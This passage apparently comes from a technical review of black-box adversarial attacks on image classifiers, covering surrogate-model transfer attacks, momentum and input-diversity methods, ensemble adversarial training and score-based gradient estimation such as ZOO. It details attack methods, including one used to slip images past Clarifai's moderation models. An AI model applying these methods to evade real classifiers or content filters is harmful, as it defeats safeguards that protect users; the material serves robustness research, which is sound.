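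Chen and colleagues base this argument on the resources the attack would need, since they did not run it on ImageNet and entered "N.A." for it in their results. They did run it on small images, where their own score-based attack succeeded more often. *Blacklight* (2020), a paper on detecting query-based attacks, also notes that the first demonstrations were untargeted attacks on small models and that targeted attacks and larger models proved much harder. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives GPT-3 as an extreme case, arguing that only a handful of companies could imitate this large language model with a surrogate.

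Juuti and colleagues tested whether more queries would help, again on MNIST and traffic signs. They ran the 2016 method for ten rounds, or 102,400 queries, and then applied the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation of 64/255, about 0.25. Their MNIST targets misclassified 24.4% of the resulting images, compared with the 73.67% reported for MetaMind at almost the same perturbation. They attributed the difference to the target's architecture, which MetaMind had not disclosed. Taking several smaller gradient steps raised the rate to 57.4%. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong digit, no version of the attack succeeded more than 17.0% of the time.

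Each round doubles the training set, but when Juuti and colleagues checked how often surrogate and target agreed on random inputs, they found no improvement after the sixth round, where Papernot and colleagues had stopped. They suspected the augmentation step, which in a two-dimensional example soon produced overlapping points, so further labels added nothing new. Their version steps toward a randomly chosen class instead and searches for better training settings, such as the learning rate. With about the same number of queries, it raised the success of targeted attacks from 10.6% to 39.3% on MNIST and from 41.1% to 84.8% on traffic signs, but it assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture.

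With only the 100 seed images, better training settings raised the surrogate's agreement with the MNIST target from 40.0% to 82.9%. The original method may have needed many of its queries only because its surrogate was badly tuned.

### A transfer attack that learns from labels

The attack's method is transfer-based, but it learns from hard labels, as a decision-based attack does, so authors classify it in different ways. *Blacklight* classifies attacks by method and separates "substitute model attacks" from query-based ones. Chen and colleagues classify them by the attacker's access, so they group this attack with others that query the target and use "no-box" for transfer attacks that send no queries.

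Training a surrogate also makes query counts harder to compare, because the number of queries per image depends partly on how many images the attacker plans to alter. A typical decision-based attack needs new queries for every image. In the Amazon test, 800 queries trained a surrogate that was used for 10,000 images, or 0.08 queries per image. An attacker who wanted to alter just one image would have needed the same 800.

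An attacker who receives scores can also train the surrogate on them. When Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates on 50 seed images per class, using the target's probabilities instead of its labels raised the success of targeted attacks from 16% to 20% on MNIST and from 25% to 35% on traffic signs. The surrogates' agreement with the target rose by at most three percentage points.

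## Transfer attacks that send no queries, 2016 to 2018

An attacker who has a good surrogate does not need to query the target. Training a surrogate from a remote service's labels seemed impractical for ImageNet, but by 2016 anyone could download trained ImageNet networks. Earlier measurements of transfer had mostly used small images, so it was unclear how often an image that fooled one of these large networks would fool another. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured this on five networks and then sent their adversarial images to a commercial service.

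### Wrong labels transfer, chosen labels mostly do not

The five networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three versions of ResNet, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Liu and colleagues picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and gave each one a target label far in meaning from its true label. They measured perturbation size by root mean square deviation (RMSD), which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, changing every pixel value by 16 gives an RMSD of 16.

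The untargeted attack ran an optimizer for 100 steps on one network's loss. With small steps, the perturbations had an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6 and always fooled the network that supplied the gradients, but the other four networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. Larger steps raised the RMSD to about 23, and the other networks then misclassified 61% to 95% of the images. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33%.

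The targeted attack transferred much less often. The surrogate gave the chosen label every time, but the other networks gave it for at most 4% of the images. Raising the RMSD to about 31 brought this rate to at most 5%.

To see why, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to images in a plane around a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. In all five networks, the correct label covered only a central area, and the edges of these areas lay close together. An untargeted attack only has to leave this area, so overshooting one network's boundary usually fools the others too. Further out, the labels differed between networks, even among the three ResNets. No network gave more than 21 of its 1,000 labels across the whole plane, so most target labels did not appear in it. The targeted fast gradient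 method, which searches along a single line, usually failed even on the surrogate.

When examples computed on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, far more often than expected by chance with 999 possible wrong labels. But the attacker cannot choose that label. For four of the five networks, the most common wrong label was "jigsaw puzzle".

### Several surrogates at once

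Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. Let $p_t^{(k)}(x')$ be the probability that surrogate $k$ gives to the target class $t$. With $K$ surrogates, the targeted attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; -\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, p_t^{(k)}(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x'), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = 1.$$

The first term is small when the surrogates' average probability for $t$ is high, and the second penalizes distance from the original image. In practice they gave all surrogates equal weight and set $\lambda$ to zero, controlling the perturbation size with the optimizer's step size instead.

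The average can be high even if the attack doesn't fool every surrogate. If three of four surrogates give the target class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it zero, the average is still 0.74. This happened in the experiments, where individual surrogates gave the target label for 63% to 99% of the images.

Each network served in turn as the target, with the other four as surrogates. The table compares these results with those from a single surrogate, shown as a range over the four possible choices.

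| Target model | Any wrong label, one surrogate | Any wrong label, four surrogates | Chosen label, one surrogate | Chosen label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 0–1% | 11% |

The untargeted attack improved even though its perturbations shrank from an RMSD of about 23 to about 17. The targeted figures all come from perturbations of about 31, so they are directly comparable. The targeted attack worked best on the ResNets, each of which had two closely related models among the surrogates. Its success rate was only 11% on GoogLeNet, which had none, and an attacker who knows nothing about the target's architecture may be in a similar position.

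### The Clarifai test

Clarifai sold image classification as an online service, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. For a photograph of a viaduct, it returned tags that included "bridge", "arch" and "river". Liu and colleagues did not know Clarifai's model or its training data, whereas in the MetaMind, Amazon and Google tests the researchers had uploaded the training data themselves.

Liu and colleagues first submitted the 100 original photographs to Clarifai and judged the returned tags correct. They then submitted 400 altered versions, 200 made with VGG-16 alone and 200 with an ensemble of every network except ResNet-152. Half of each set were untargeted and half were targeted. They did not use Clarifai's answers to improve any image.

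Most of the untargeted images fooled the service, though the paper gives no percentage. Among the targeted images, 57% of those made with VGG-16 and 76% of those made with the ensemble received tags unrelated to their true content, while 2% and 18% respectively received tags close to the target label. For example, Clarifai's tags for a picture of rose hips included "Buddha" and "temple" when the target was "stupa" (a Buddhist shrine). The researchers judged for themselves which tags were "close" or "unrelated", because Clarifai's labels didn't match the set used for the targets.

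The 57% and 76% are hard to interpret because noise alone can change a label. Random noise with an RMSD of 28 made their five networks misclassify 21% to 45% of images, and they did not report sending noisy images to Clarifai. The ensemble's images also had larger perturbations than VGG-16's, with an RMSD of about 31 compared with 24. The 18% is better evidence of transfer because noise never produced the target label on any of the five networks, and larger perturbations had not helped targeted attacks from a single surrogate.

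### Overfitting to the surrogate

Taking many small gradient steps fools the surrogate more reliably than taking one large step, but the resulting images often transfer less well. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared this to a model overfitting its training data and doing badly on new data. In their analogy, the attacker "trains" an image on the surrogates, and transfer to an unseen network corresponds to accuracy on unseen data. Using several surrogates is then like using more training data, and other remedies for overfitting might carry over.

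Their own remedy was momentum, a standard technique in training neural networks. The attacker keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps according to its sign:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_{n+1}).$$

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, stops a step with unusually steep slopes from dominating the total. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and setting $\mu = 0$ gives the ordinary iterative method. In an attack of $N$ steps, each step has size $\alpha = \epsilon/N$.

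If the normalized slopes at one pixel over four steps are 3, 2, −4 and 1, the ordinary method moves the pixel up, up, down and up, for a net change of two steps. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 5, 1 and 2, so the pixel moves up four times. The negative slope at the third step may reflect a quirk of the surrogate that other networks don't share, and momentum keeps it from reversing the pixel's direction. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also noted that steadier steps make the perturbation larger in the L2 norm, which may help transfer. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more of the permitted L-infinity budget.

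Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed a different remedy. Developers often train networks on randomly resized or cropped copies of each photograph so that the networks don't memorize irrelevant detail. Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to the attack:

$$x_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x_n + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, T(x_n; p), y))\big).$$

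At each step, with probability $p$, the function $T$ enlarges the 299-by-299 image to a random size of at most 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330 by 330; otherwise, it leaves the image unchanged. The Clip function keeps the updated image within $\epsilon$ of the original. The final image has to mislead the surrogate at many sizes and positions, so it is less likely to depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. An attacker can combine the two methods by using the gradient of the transformed image in the momentum formula.

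Xie and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 15 levels out of 255. They transformed half the inputs. The table gives the share of images misclassified when Inception-v3 was the only surrogate. The last column shows results for a network trained to resist transferred examples.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
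|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Many steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, input transformations | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Many steps, momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| Many steps, both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Using many steps instead of one made the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate but weaker on every other network, as expected if the attack overfits to the surrogate. The two remedies together more than quadrupled the transfer rate to ordinary networks. ResNet-152 was an even better surrogate. With both remedies, examples made on it fooled the other three ordinary networks 75% to 79% of the time.

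Dong and colleagues also combined surrogates differently from Liu and colleagues, averaging the models' logits rather than their probabilities. With Inception-v3 as the target and three surrogates, the momentum attack succeeded on 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that an adaptive version of the 2017 momentum method had a higher average success rate than the original on every model tested. It also modifies NCS, a newer momentum attack, in a similar way and claims that the result transfers better than any previous optimization-based attack.

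### Why adversarial examples transfer

These methods assume that different networks have similar decision boundaries. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how similar the boundaries are, using MNIST and DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection.

Tramèr and colleagues began by counting the directions in which a step crosses a network's decision boundary. If a step along the gradient overshoots the boundary, a step in a slightly different direction may also cross it. Suppose any direction works if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least $\alpha$. They proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ such directions can all be perpendicular to one another (or as many as there are pixels, if that is fewer). If a cosine of 0.2 is enough, the limit is 25. The more of these directions a network has, the more likely it is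 to share some with another network.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, on two fully connected MNIST networks with perturbations of L2 size 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the target 89% of the time. The abstract gives the figure of 25, but two convolutional networks, the type most image classifiers use, shared only about two of 15 directions.

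They then moved from a digit along an adversarial direction and reached the surrogate's decision boundary after 1.64 units on average. The target's boundary was only 0.32 units from that point. Adversarial training of the target increased this gap to 0.63. A budget of 5 units is more than enough to cross both boundaries, which explains why a network that resists attacks computed from its own gradients can still be fooled by attacks computed from another network's.

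Some transfer may come from the data rather than any particular model. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models that tell 3s from 7s by shifting each digit 4 units in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other. This requires some labelled digits but no surrogate model. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

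Transfer is not inevitable, however. The same group added two coloured pixels to each digit, with opposite signs for a 3 and equal signs for a 7. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel is informative on its own. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit. Both models remained easy to fool. The usual faint changes fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the added pixel in the centre fooled the quadratic model. Neither attack worked on the other model, although more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the two types before the group added the pixels. It is an open question whether any natural dataset prevents transfer this completely.

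Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked for properties of the two models that predict transfer. If the target's loss is roughly linear around an image and the attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon \,\|\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}\|_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Two of their three measures correspond to the factors in this product: the size of the target's gradients, which reflects how vulnerable it is to any attack, and the alignment of the two gradients. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss. A complex surrogate tends to have an irregular loss that changes with the training data, so the attack can stop at a local peak that the target doesn't have. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss and usually gives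 examples that transfer better.

They tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to convolutional networks. Their attacker sent no queries and trained the surrogate on separate data. The experiments supported all three measures and suggest that a developer can reduce transfer by keeping the model's input gradients small.

Liu and colleagues' results are difficult to reconcile with a purely linear account. On ImageNet, they found that the average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, and concluded that the gradients were almost perpendicular. These cosines are still several times the roughly 0.003 typical of two random directions in the networks' 150,528-dimensional input space. But by the formula, a perturbation with an RMSD of 23 and a cosine of 0.02 has no more effect on the target than one with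 an RMSD of about 0.5 along the target's own gradient. The small-step attacks that fooled each network directly used an RMSD of at least 1.2. The linear approximation therefore probably explains only part of the transfer between large networks, with the curvature of the loss and the shared position of the boundaries explaining the rest.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The 2016 experiments had shown that a network trained on its own single-step adversarial examples could still misclassify those generated on a surrogate network. Dong and colleagues attribute this weakness to the network generating its own training examples, since it can then lower its training loss by producing weak examples, without becoming robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, takes some of the examples from other networks, so those examples do not depend on the weights being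 trained.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the procedure. The developer trains several reference networks, then uses the fast gradient sign method on each one to compute an adversarial version of every training image. The new network trains on these images, which it cannot weaken by adjusting its own weights. Because single-step examples transfer well, the images resemble what a black-box attacker would send. The method also requires little enough computation to use on ImageNet.

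Networks trained this way resisted early transfer attacks well. Dong and colleagues tested three of them, two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2, which they considered the most robust ImageNet networks then available. With a limit of 16 levels, these networks misclassified 11.3%, 10.9% and 4.8% of single-step examples made with an ordinary Inception-v3, compared with 25% to 28% for ordinary networks.

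Better transfer attacks removed much of this protection. In the table, the attacker targets each defended network in turn, using the other two defended networks and four ordinary ones as surrogates.

| Attack | Inception-v3, version 1 | Inception-v3, version 2 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (Dong and colleagues) | 15.4% | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| Momentum (Dong and colleagues) | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
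| Momentum (Xie and colleagues) | 22.8% | 26.1% | 15.8% |
| Momentum and input transformations (Xie and colleagues) | 44.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |

The two groups used different images and slightly different settings, and their results for momentum alone differ by up to 15 percentage points, so only comparisons within a group are reliable. The attacker in these tests also had two networks trained with the same defence as the target. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the combined attack succeeded on 35.2%, 29.4% and 19.0% of images.

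Attacks still rarely forced a network to give a chosen label. Even with a limit of 48 levels, Dong and colleagues' targeted attack worked on less than 1% of images against each defended network, compared with 11% to 18% against ordinary networks. Researchers kept working on targeted transfer for years, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* cites two papers from 2023 devoted to it.

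A competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, with changes to each pixel limited to between 4 and 16 levels. Momentum attacks by Dong and colleagues won both the untargeted and the targeted contest. Xie and colleagues later tested attacks on rebuilt versions of the three best defences and on three of the organisers' baseline networks. They reported an average success rate of 73.0% for their combined attack, compared with 66.4% for momentum alone.

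However, the 73.0% average overstates how well the attack transferred, because the attacker's eight surrogates included all three baselines, which makes half of the average a white-box result. On the three submitted defences alone, the combined attack averaged 51.4% and momentum 35.7%, a gain of 15.7 points, compared with the 6.6 reported for the full average. The combined attack fooled the second-placed defence on 69.8% of images, but that defence randomly resized and padded its inputs, the same transformation the attack had used. The attack succeeded on only 20.0% of images against the winning defence, which removed perturbations with a denoising network.

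*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) targeted defences of this kind, noting that they resisted transferred examples but were not robust to white-box attacks.

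## Estimating gradients from output scores, 2016 and 2017

Transfer attacks could make large networks misclassify images, but they rarely produced the label the attacker had chosen. An attacker who receives scores can measure how the target responds to each change in the input, without relying on two models sharing a weakness. But images have so many input values that testing them one at a time on a network such as Inception-v3 takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

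### Greedy search over a few pixels

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, avoids testing every pixel. Their first attack needs no scores. It sets a randomly chosen pixel to an extreme value and checks the label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels changed the label at the strongest setting. However, that setting could push the pixel outside the range that an ordinary image file can store.

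To stay within the range, they used the output scores in a local search that tries to lower the probability of the correct class. In the first round, the attacker picks 10% of the pixels at random and tests each one by sending a copy of the image in which only that pixel differs. The attacker then changes the five pixels that lowered the probability most in the working image and checks whether the label has flipped. If it hasn't, the next round tests only the pixels in small squares around those five. The search runs for at most 150 rounds, which limits it to 750 changed pixels. The attack is untargeted, because it only lowers the probability of the correct class and the attacker can't choose which class replaces it, although Ilyas and colleagues later described it as targeted.

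Each test measures how strongly one pixel affects the score, which is a crude estimate of a slope. On ImageNet, more than 23% of the pixels the search chose were among the 10% with the steepest true slopes.

On CIFAR-10, the search raised the error rates of four networks from below 20% to about 98% while changing 3% to 4% of the pixels. It worked less well on STL-10, whose photographs measure 96 by 96 pixels, raising error rates from between 26% and 44% to between 53% and 66%. On ImageNet, four networks misclassified 72% to 94% of the images after the search changed about 0.5% of the pixels. These rates include images the networks had already misclassified before the changes.

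Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also report that the search usually beat the fast gradient sign method, even though that method uses the target's gradients. This is weak evidence because their white-box baseline performed oddly. On MNIST, it raised one network's error rate to only 1.65% and found no adversarial image for another.

The paper gives no average number of queries. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of 75,000 per image, from 500 queries in each of 150 rounds, but this is a maximum. Successful attacks on CIFAR-10 changed at most 38 of the 1,024 pixels on average, at five per round, so they took an average of about eight rounds and no more than about 4,000 queries.

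### A loss made from probabilities

Chen and colleagues estimated the slopes explicitly. They named their attack ZOO, after zeroth-order optimization, which uses the values of a function and never its gradient. Their starting point was Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, one of the strongest of the time, which searches for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x', t).$$

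The first term keeps the altered image close to the original $x$. The function $f$ measures how far the attack is from producing the target label $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. Carlini and Wagner compute $f$ from the logits, which a customer of a service does not receive, so Chen and colleagues rewrote it in terms of the output probabilities:

$$f(x', t) = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} \log p_i(x') - \log p_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

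With $\kappa = 0$, the setting they used, $f$ is the amount by which the target class's score falls short of the highest score among the other classes. It stays at zero once the target class has the highest score or ties for it, which is why people call it a hinge loss. After that, the attack only has to reduce the perturbation size. An untargeted attack instead uses the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes.

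For a softmax classifier, the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the black-box loss is the same as the white-box loss.

Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives almost all the probability to one class. Inception-v3 classified one of their photographs as a bagel with 97.0% probability and gave "grand piano" 0.0006%. If a change to the image doubles the piano's probability, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks by only 0.000006, from about 0.97. The difference between their logarithms falls from 12.0 to 11.3, which gives the optimizer a clear signal that the change helped.

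### Finite differences, one coordinate at a time

To estimate the slope of $f$ at one input value, or coordinate, the attacker sends two queries. One raises the value by a small amount $h$ and the other lowers it by the same amount:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001. This formula, called the symmetric difference quotient, is more accurate than a one-sided estimate because the curvature term in the Taylor expansion of $f$ is the same in both directions and cancels in the subtraction. The remaining error is proportional to $h^2$ rather than $h$.

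A 299-by-299 image with three colour channels has 268,203 coordinates, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two per coordinate. Gradient descent may need hundreds of steps, and a hundred would take 53.6 million queries. ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent. The attacker picks coordinates at random, estimates their slopes and updates them without waiting for the rest of the gradient. Chen and colleagues handled 128 coordinates in each iteration, which used 256 queries.

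They tried two ways to turn a slope into an update. Newton's method also uses an estimate of the curvature, which costs just one extra query for all the coordinates together. It was slower and gave larger perturbations than Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks, in all four tests on small images. Adam keeps two running averages for each coordinate, one of its past slopes and one of their squares:

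$$m_i \leftarrow 0.9\, m_i + 0.1\, \hat g_i, \qquad v_i \leftarrow 0.999\, v_i + 0.001\, \hat g_i^2.$$

Both averages start at zero, so after $T_i$ updates of coordinate $i$ the attacker corrects for this by dividing $m_i$ by $1 - 0.9^{T_i}$ and $v_i$ by $1 - 0.999^{T_i}$. With $\hat m_i$ and $\hat v_i$ for the corrected values and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}},$$

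apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first update, $\hat m_i$ equals $\hat g_i$ and $\hat v_i$ equals $\hat g_i^2$, so the coordinate moves by $\eta$ whatever the size of the slope. Only the sign matters. Later updates are smaller where the estimated slopes keep changing sign.

Chen and colleagues argued that an attack does not need accurate slopes, since the fast gradient sign method uses only their signs. *Prior Convictions* (2018) supports this with a single-step attack that used the true gradient at a random 20% of the coordinates and random signs at the rest. It still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Half of the random signs are correct by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were right, the same share as for the surrogate in the cat example.

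### Shrinking the search on large images

Even with coordinate descent, 268,203 coordinates are too many to explore in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for a small noise image and enlarged it to full size before adding it to the photograph. A noise image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, so estimating a full gradient takes 6,144 queries instead of 536,406. Because the noise is enlarged, it cannot contain fine detail.

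A large search space takes too long to search, but a small one may contain no adversarial example, so Chen and colleagues used a hierarchical schedule. The attacker starts with the 32-by-32 noise image, enlarges it when progress stalls, and continues from there. For the hardest attack, they moved to 64 by 64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 by 128 at iteration 10,000, which brought the search space to 49,152 values.

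In the larger spaces, the attacker also uses a form of importance sampling instead of picking coordinates uniformly. Pixels near the main object usually matter more than those in the corners, and the noise found so far shows roughly where the important pixels are. The attacker divides the image into regions, finds the largest change in each, and samples coordinates more often from regions where that change is large.

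Chen and colleagues tested untargeted ZOO attacks on Inception-v3 with 150 photographs, using only the 32-by-32 space and a limit of 1,500 iterations. That limit allows 192,000 slope estimates, or about 384,000 queries, per photograph. They point out that this is fewer estimates than the photograph has values, but it is enough to cover every value in the reduced space about 62 times. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, compared with 100% for the white-box attack. ZOO's perturbations were about three times as large in the L2 norm (1.20 against 0.37), but Chen and colleagues still found the altered images visually indistinguishable from the originals.

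Chen and colleagues' evidence for targeted attacks on ImageNet is a single photograph of a bagel. They chose it because the untargeted attack had failed on it, and they made the task harder by setting "grand piano" as the target label. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. The full run of 20,000 iterations took about 260 minutes and 5.1 million queries. At the end, "grand piano" was the top label with a probability of just over 0.6%, and "bagel" was just below it.

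The run was repeated with one technique removed at a time. Without the hierarchical schedule, the attack never succeeded. Without importance sampling, it succeeded at iteration 17,403, about 560,000 queries later than in the original run. These results come from a single photograph, so they don't show how much the number of queries varies, but Ilyas and colleagues also estimated that targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers in this period took "on the order of millions of queries".

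### The comparison with surrogate attacks

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box attack and the 2016 surrogate method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked the surrogate with both the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Attack | MNIST, any wrong label | MNIST, chosen label | CIFAR-10, any wrong label | CIFAR-10, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Carlini and Wagner) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
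| ZOO with Adam | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign method | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Surrogate, Carlini and Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

ZOO's perturbations were also nearly as small as the white-box ones, averaging 1.50 in L2 size compared with 1.48 in the untargeted MNIST test. This fits its design, since ZOO minimizes the same function on the same model and differs only in estimating the gradients from output scores.

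The surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which favoured the surrogate attacks. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know the architecture would do worse. The fast gradient sign method also had a large perturbation limit of 0.4, so a tight limit doesn't explain its lower success rate.

ZOO, however, could make far more queries than the surrogate attack. The surrogate started from 150 images and went through five rounds of augmentation, which the 2016 formula puts at 4,800 queries for the whole experiment. ZOO could run for 3,000 iterations on each MNIST digit, or 768,000 queries, and repeat this for up to nine values of $c$. Chen and colleagues reported the minutes per attack but not the queries, so the table doesn't show which method does better with the same number of queries. On their own computer, queries took only processing time, and ZOO looked practical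 at 1.4 minutes per digit.

### Estimating slopes for groups of pixels

Bhagoji and colleagues evaluated attacks partly by the number of queries they used. They used finite-difference gradient estimates directly in the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. At two queries per coordinate, estimating one gradient takes 1,568 queries on MNIST and 6,144 on CIFAR-10. To reduce this number, they randomly grouped the coordinates and estimated one slope per group by shifting all its members together. Using groups of eight, for example, reduces the number to 196 on MNIST and 768 on CIFAR-10.

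Grouping saves queries but makes the gradient estimate less accurate, because some pixels in a group should move in the opposite direction from the rest. Suppose that in the cat example, brightening helps at a random half of the pixels and darkening helps at the others. In a group of eight, the effects partly cancel, and shifting the whole group in the better direction achieves on average 27% of what eight correct shifts would. Each one-grey-level shift of the image then narrows the gap between cat and dog by about 0.055 instead of 0.2. The image reaches the boundary after about 18 grey levels instead of five, but estimating the gradient takes 2,500 queries instead of 20,000.

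Their other method uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most. The attacker estimates slopes along only a limited number of these directions. Unlike random grouping, this method requires images similar to the target's inputs.

Untargeted single-step attacks with 200 to 800 queries per image reached success rates of up to 90%. Iterative attacks, targeted or untargeted, took around 8,000 queries and reached up to 100%. Bhagoji and colleagues compared their attack with ZOO by running time, not queries, and found that ZOO took up to 160 times longer for similar success rates. ZOO also has a harder task, because it searches for the smallest perturbation, whereas the gradient sign methods only have to stay within a fixed limit.

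Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked two image-moderation models hosted by Clarifai, whose tagging service Liu and colleagues had fooled with transferred images. They needed about 200 queries and a minute per image to produce pictures that the models classified as acceptable. In their printed example, the label changed from "drug" with 0.99 confidence to "safe" with 0.96. The perturbation limit was 32 levels out of 255, twice what Dong and colleagues had used in most of their transfer tests, but the content was still clearly visible.

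Their results also cast doubt on ensemble adversarial training, which had held up well against the first transfer attacks. The iterative attack fooled networks trained this way, or with ordinary adversarial training on single-step examples, more than 70% of the time. It estimates the gradient on the target itself, so it doesn't depend on transfer. Only Mądry and colleagues' iterative adversarial training stayed robust against every black-box attack in the comparison.

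### Training a network to alter images

ZOO and the grouped attack both start from scratch on every image. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Machine Learning as an Adversarial Service*, instead trained a second neural network that takes in an image and outputs an altered version. Its training loss has two parts. One is the mean squared difference between the two images, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The other is $-|p_{\text{adv}} - p_{\text{source}}|$, which falls as the target's scores for the altered image move away from its scores for the original. The attacker cannot backpropagate through the target, so the training signal has to come from the target's scores.

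The success rate depends heavily on $\alpha$. On MNIST, the altered digits fooled the target 40.2% of the time at $\alpha = 80$, 80.9% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.23% at $\alpha = 1$. The abstract reports the 99.23% result as a fall in accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77%. But Hayes and Danezis write that with $\alpha$ below 10, the altered digits "look nothing like their source", so 80.9% is the fairer figure. The attacking network needed little data. It cut the target's accuracy to 12.8% when trained on 600 digits, and to 12.2% when trained on the full training set.

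They also compared their attack with surrogate attacks and ZOO on the 10,000 MNIST test digits.

| Attack | Success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign method | 63.6% | 28 hours |
| Surrogate, Carlini and Wagner | 59.9% | 32 hours |
| ZOO, 100 iterations | 70.7% | 5.6 hours |
| ZOO, 500 iterations | 100% | 20 hours |
| Attacking network, $\alpha = 25$ | 71.7% | 5 minutes |
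| Attacking network, $\alpha = 5$ | 91.7% | 5 minutes |

The times reflect the set-up more than the methods, since Chen and colleagues had trained their MNIST surrogate in about six minutes. The success rates are more informative. At ZOO's usual 256 queries per iteration, 100 iterations take 25,600 queries per digit, yet the success rate was only seven percentage points higher than with a single surrogate used for all 10,000 digits. ZOO needed about 128,000 queries per digit to reach a 100% success rate. Hayes and Danezis call their own perturbations marginally larger than ZOO's, but they list average L-infinity sizes of at least 1.23, compared with 0.21 to 0.26 for ZOO. A value above 1 is impossible when pixels run from 0 to 1, so the figures may be on different scales.

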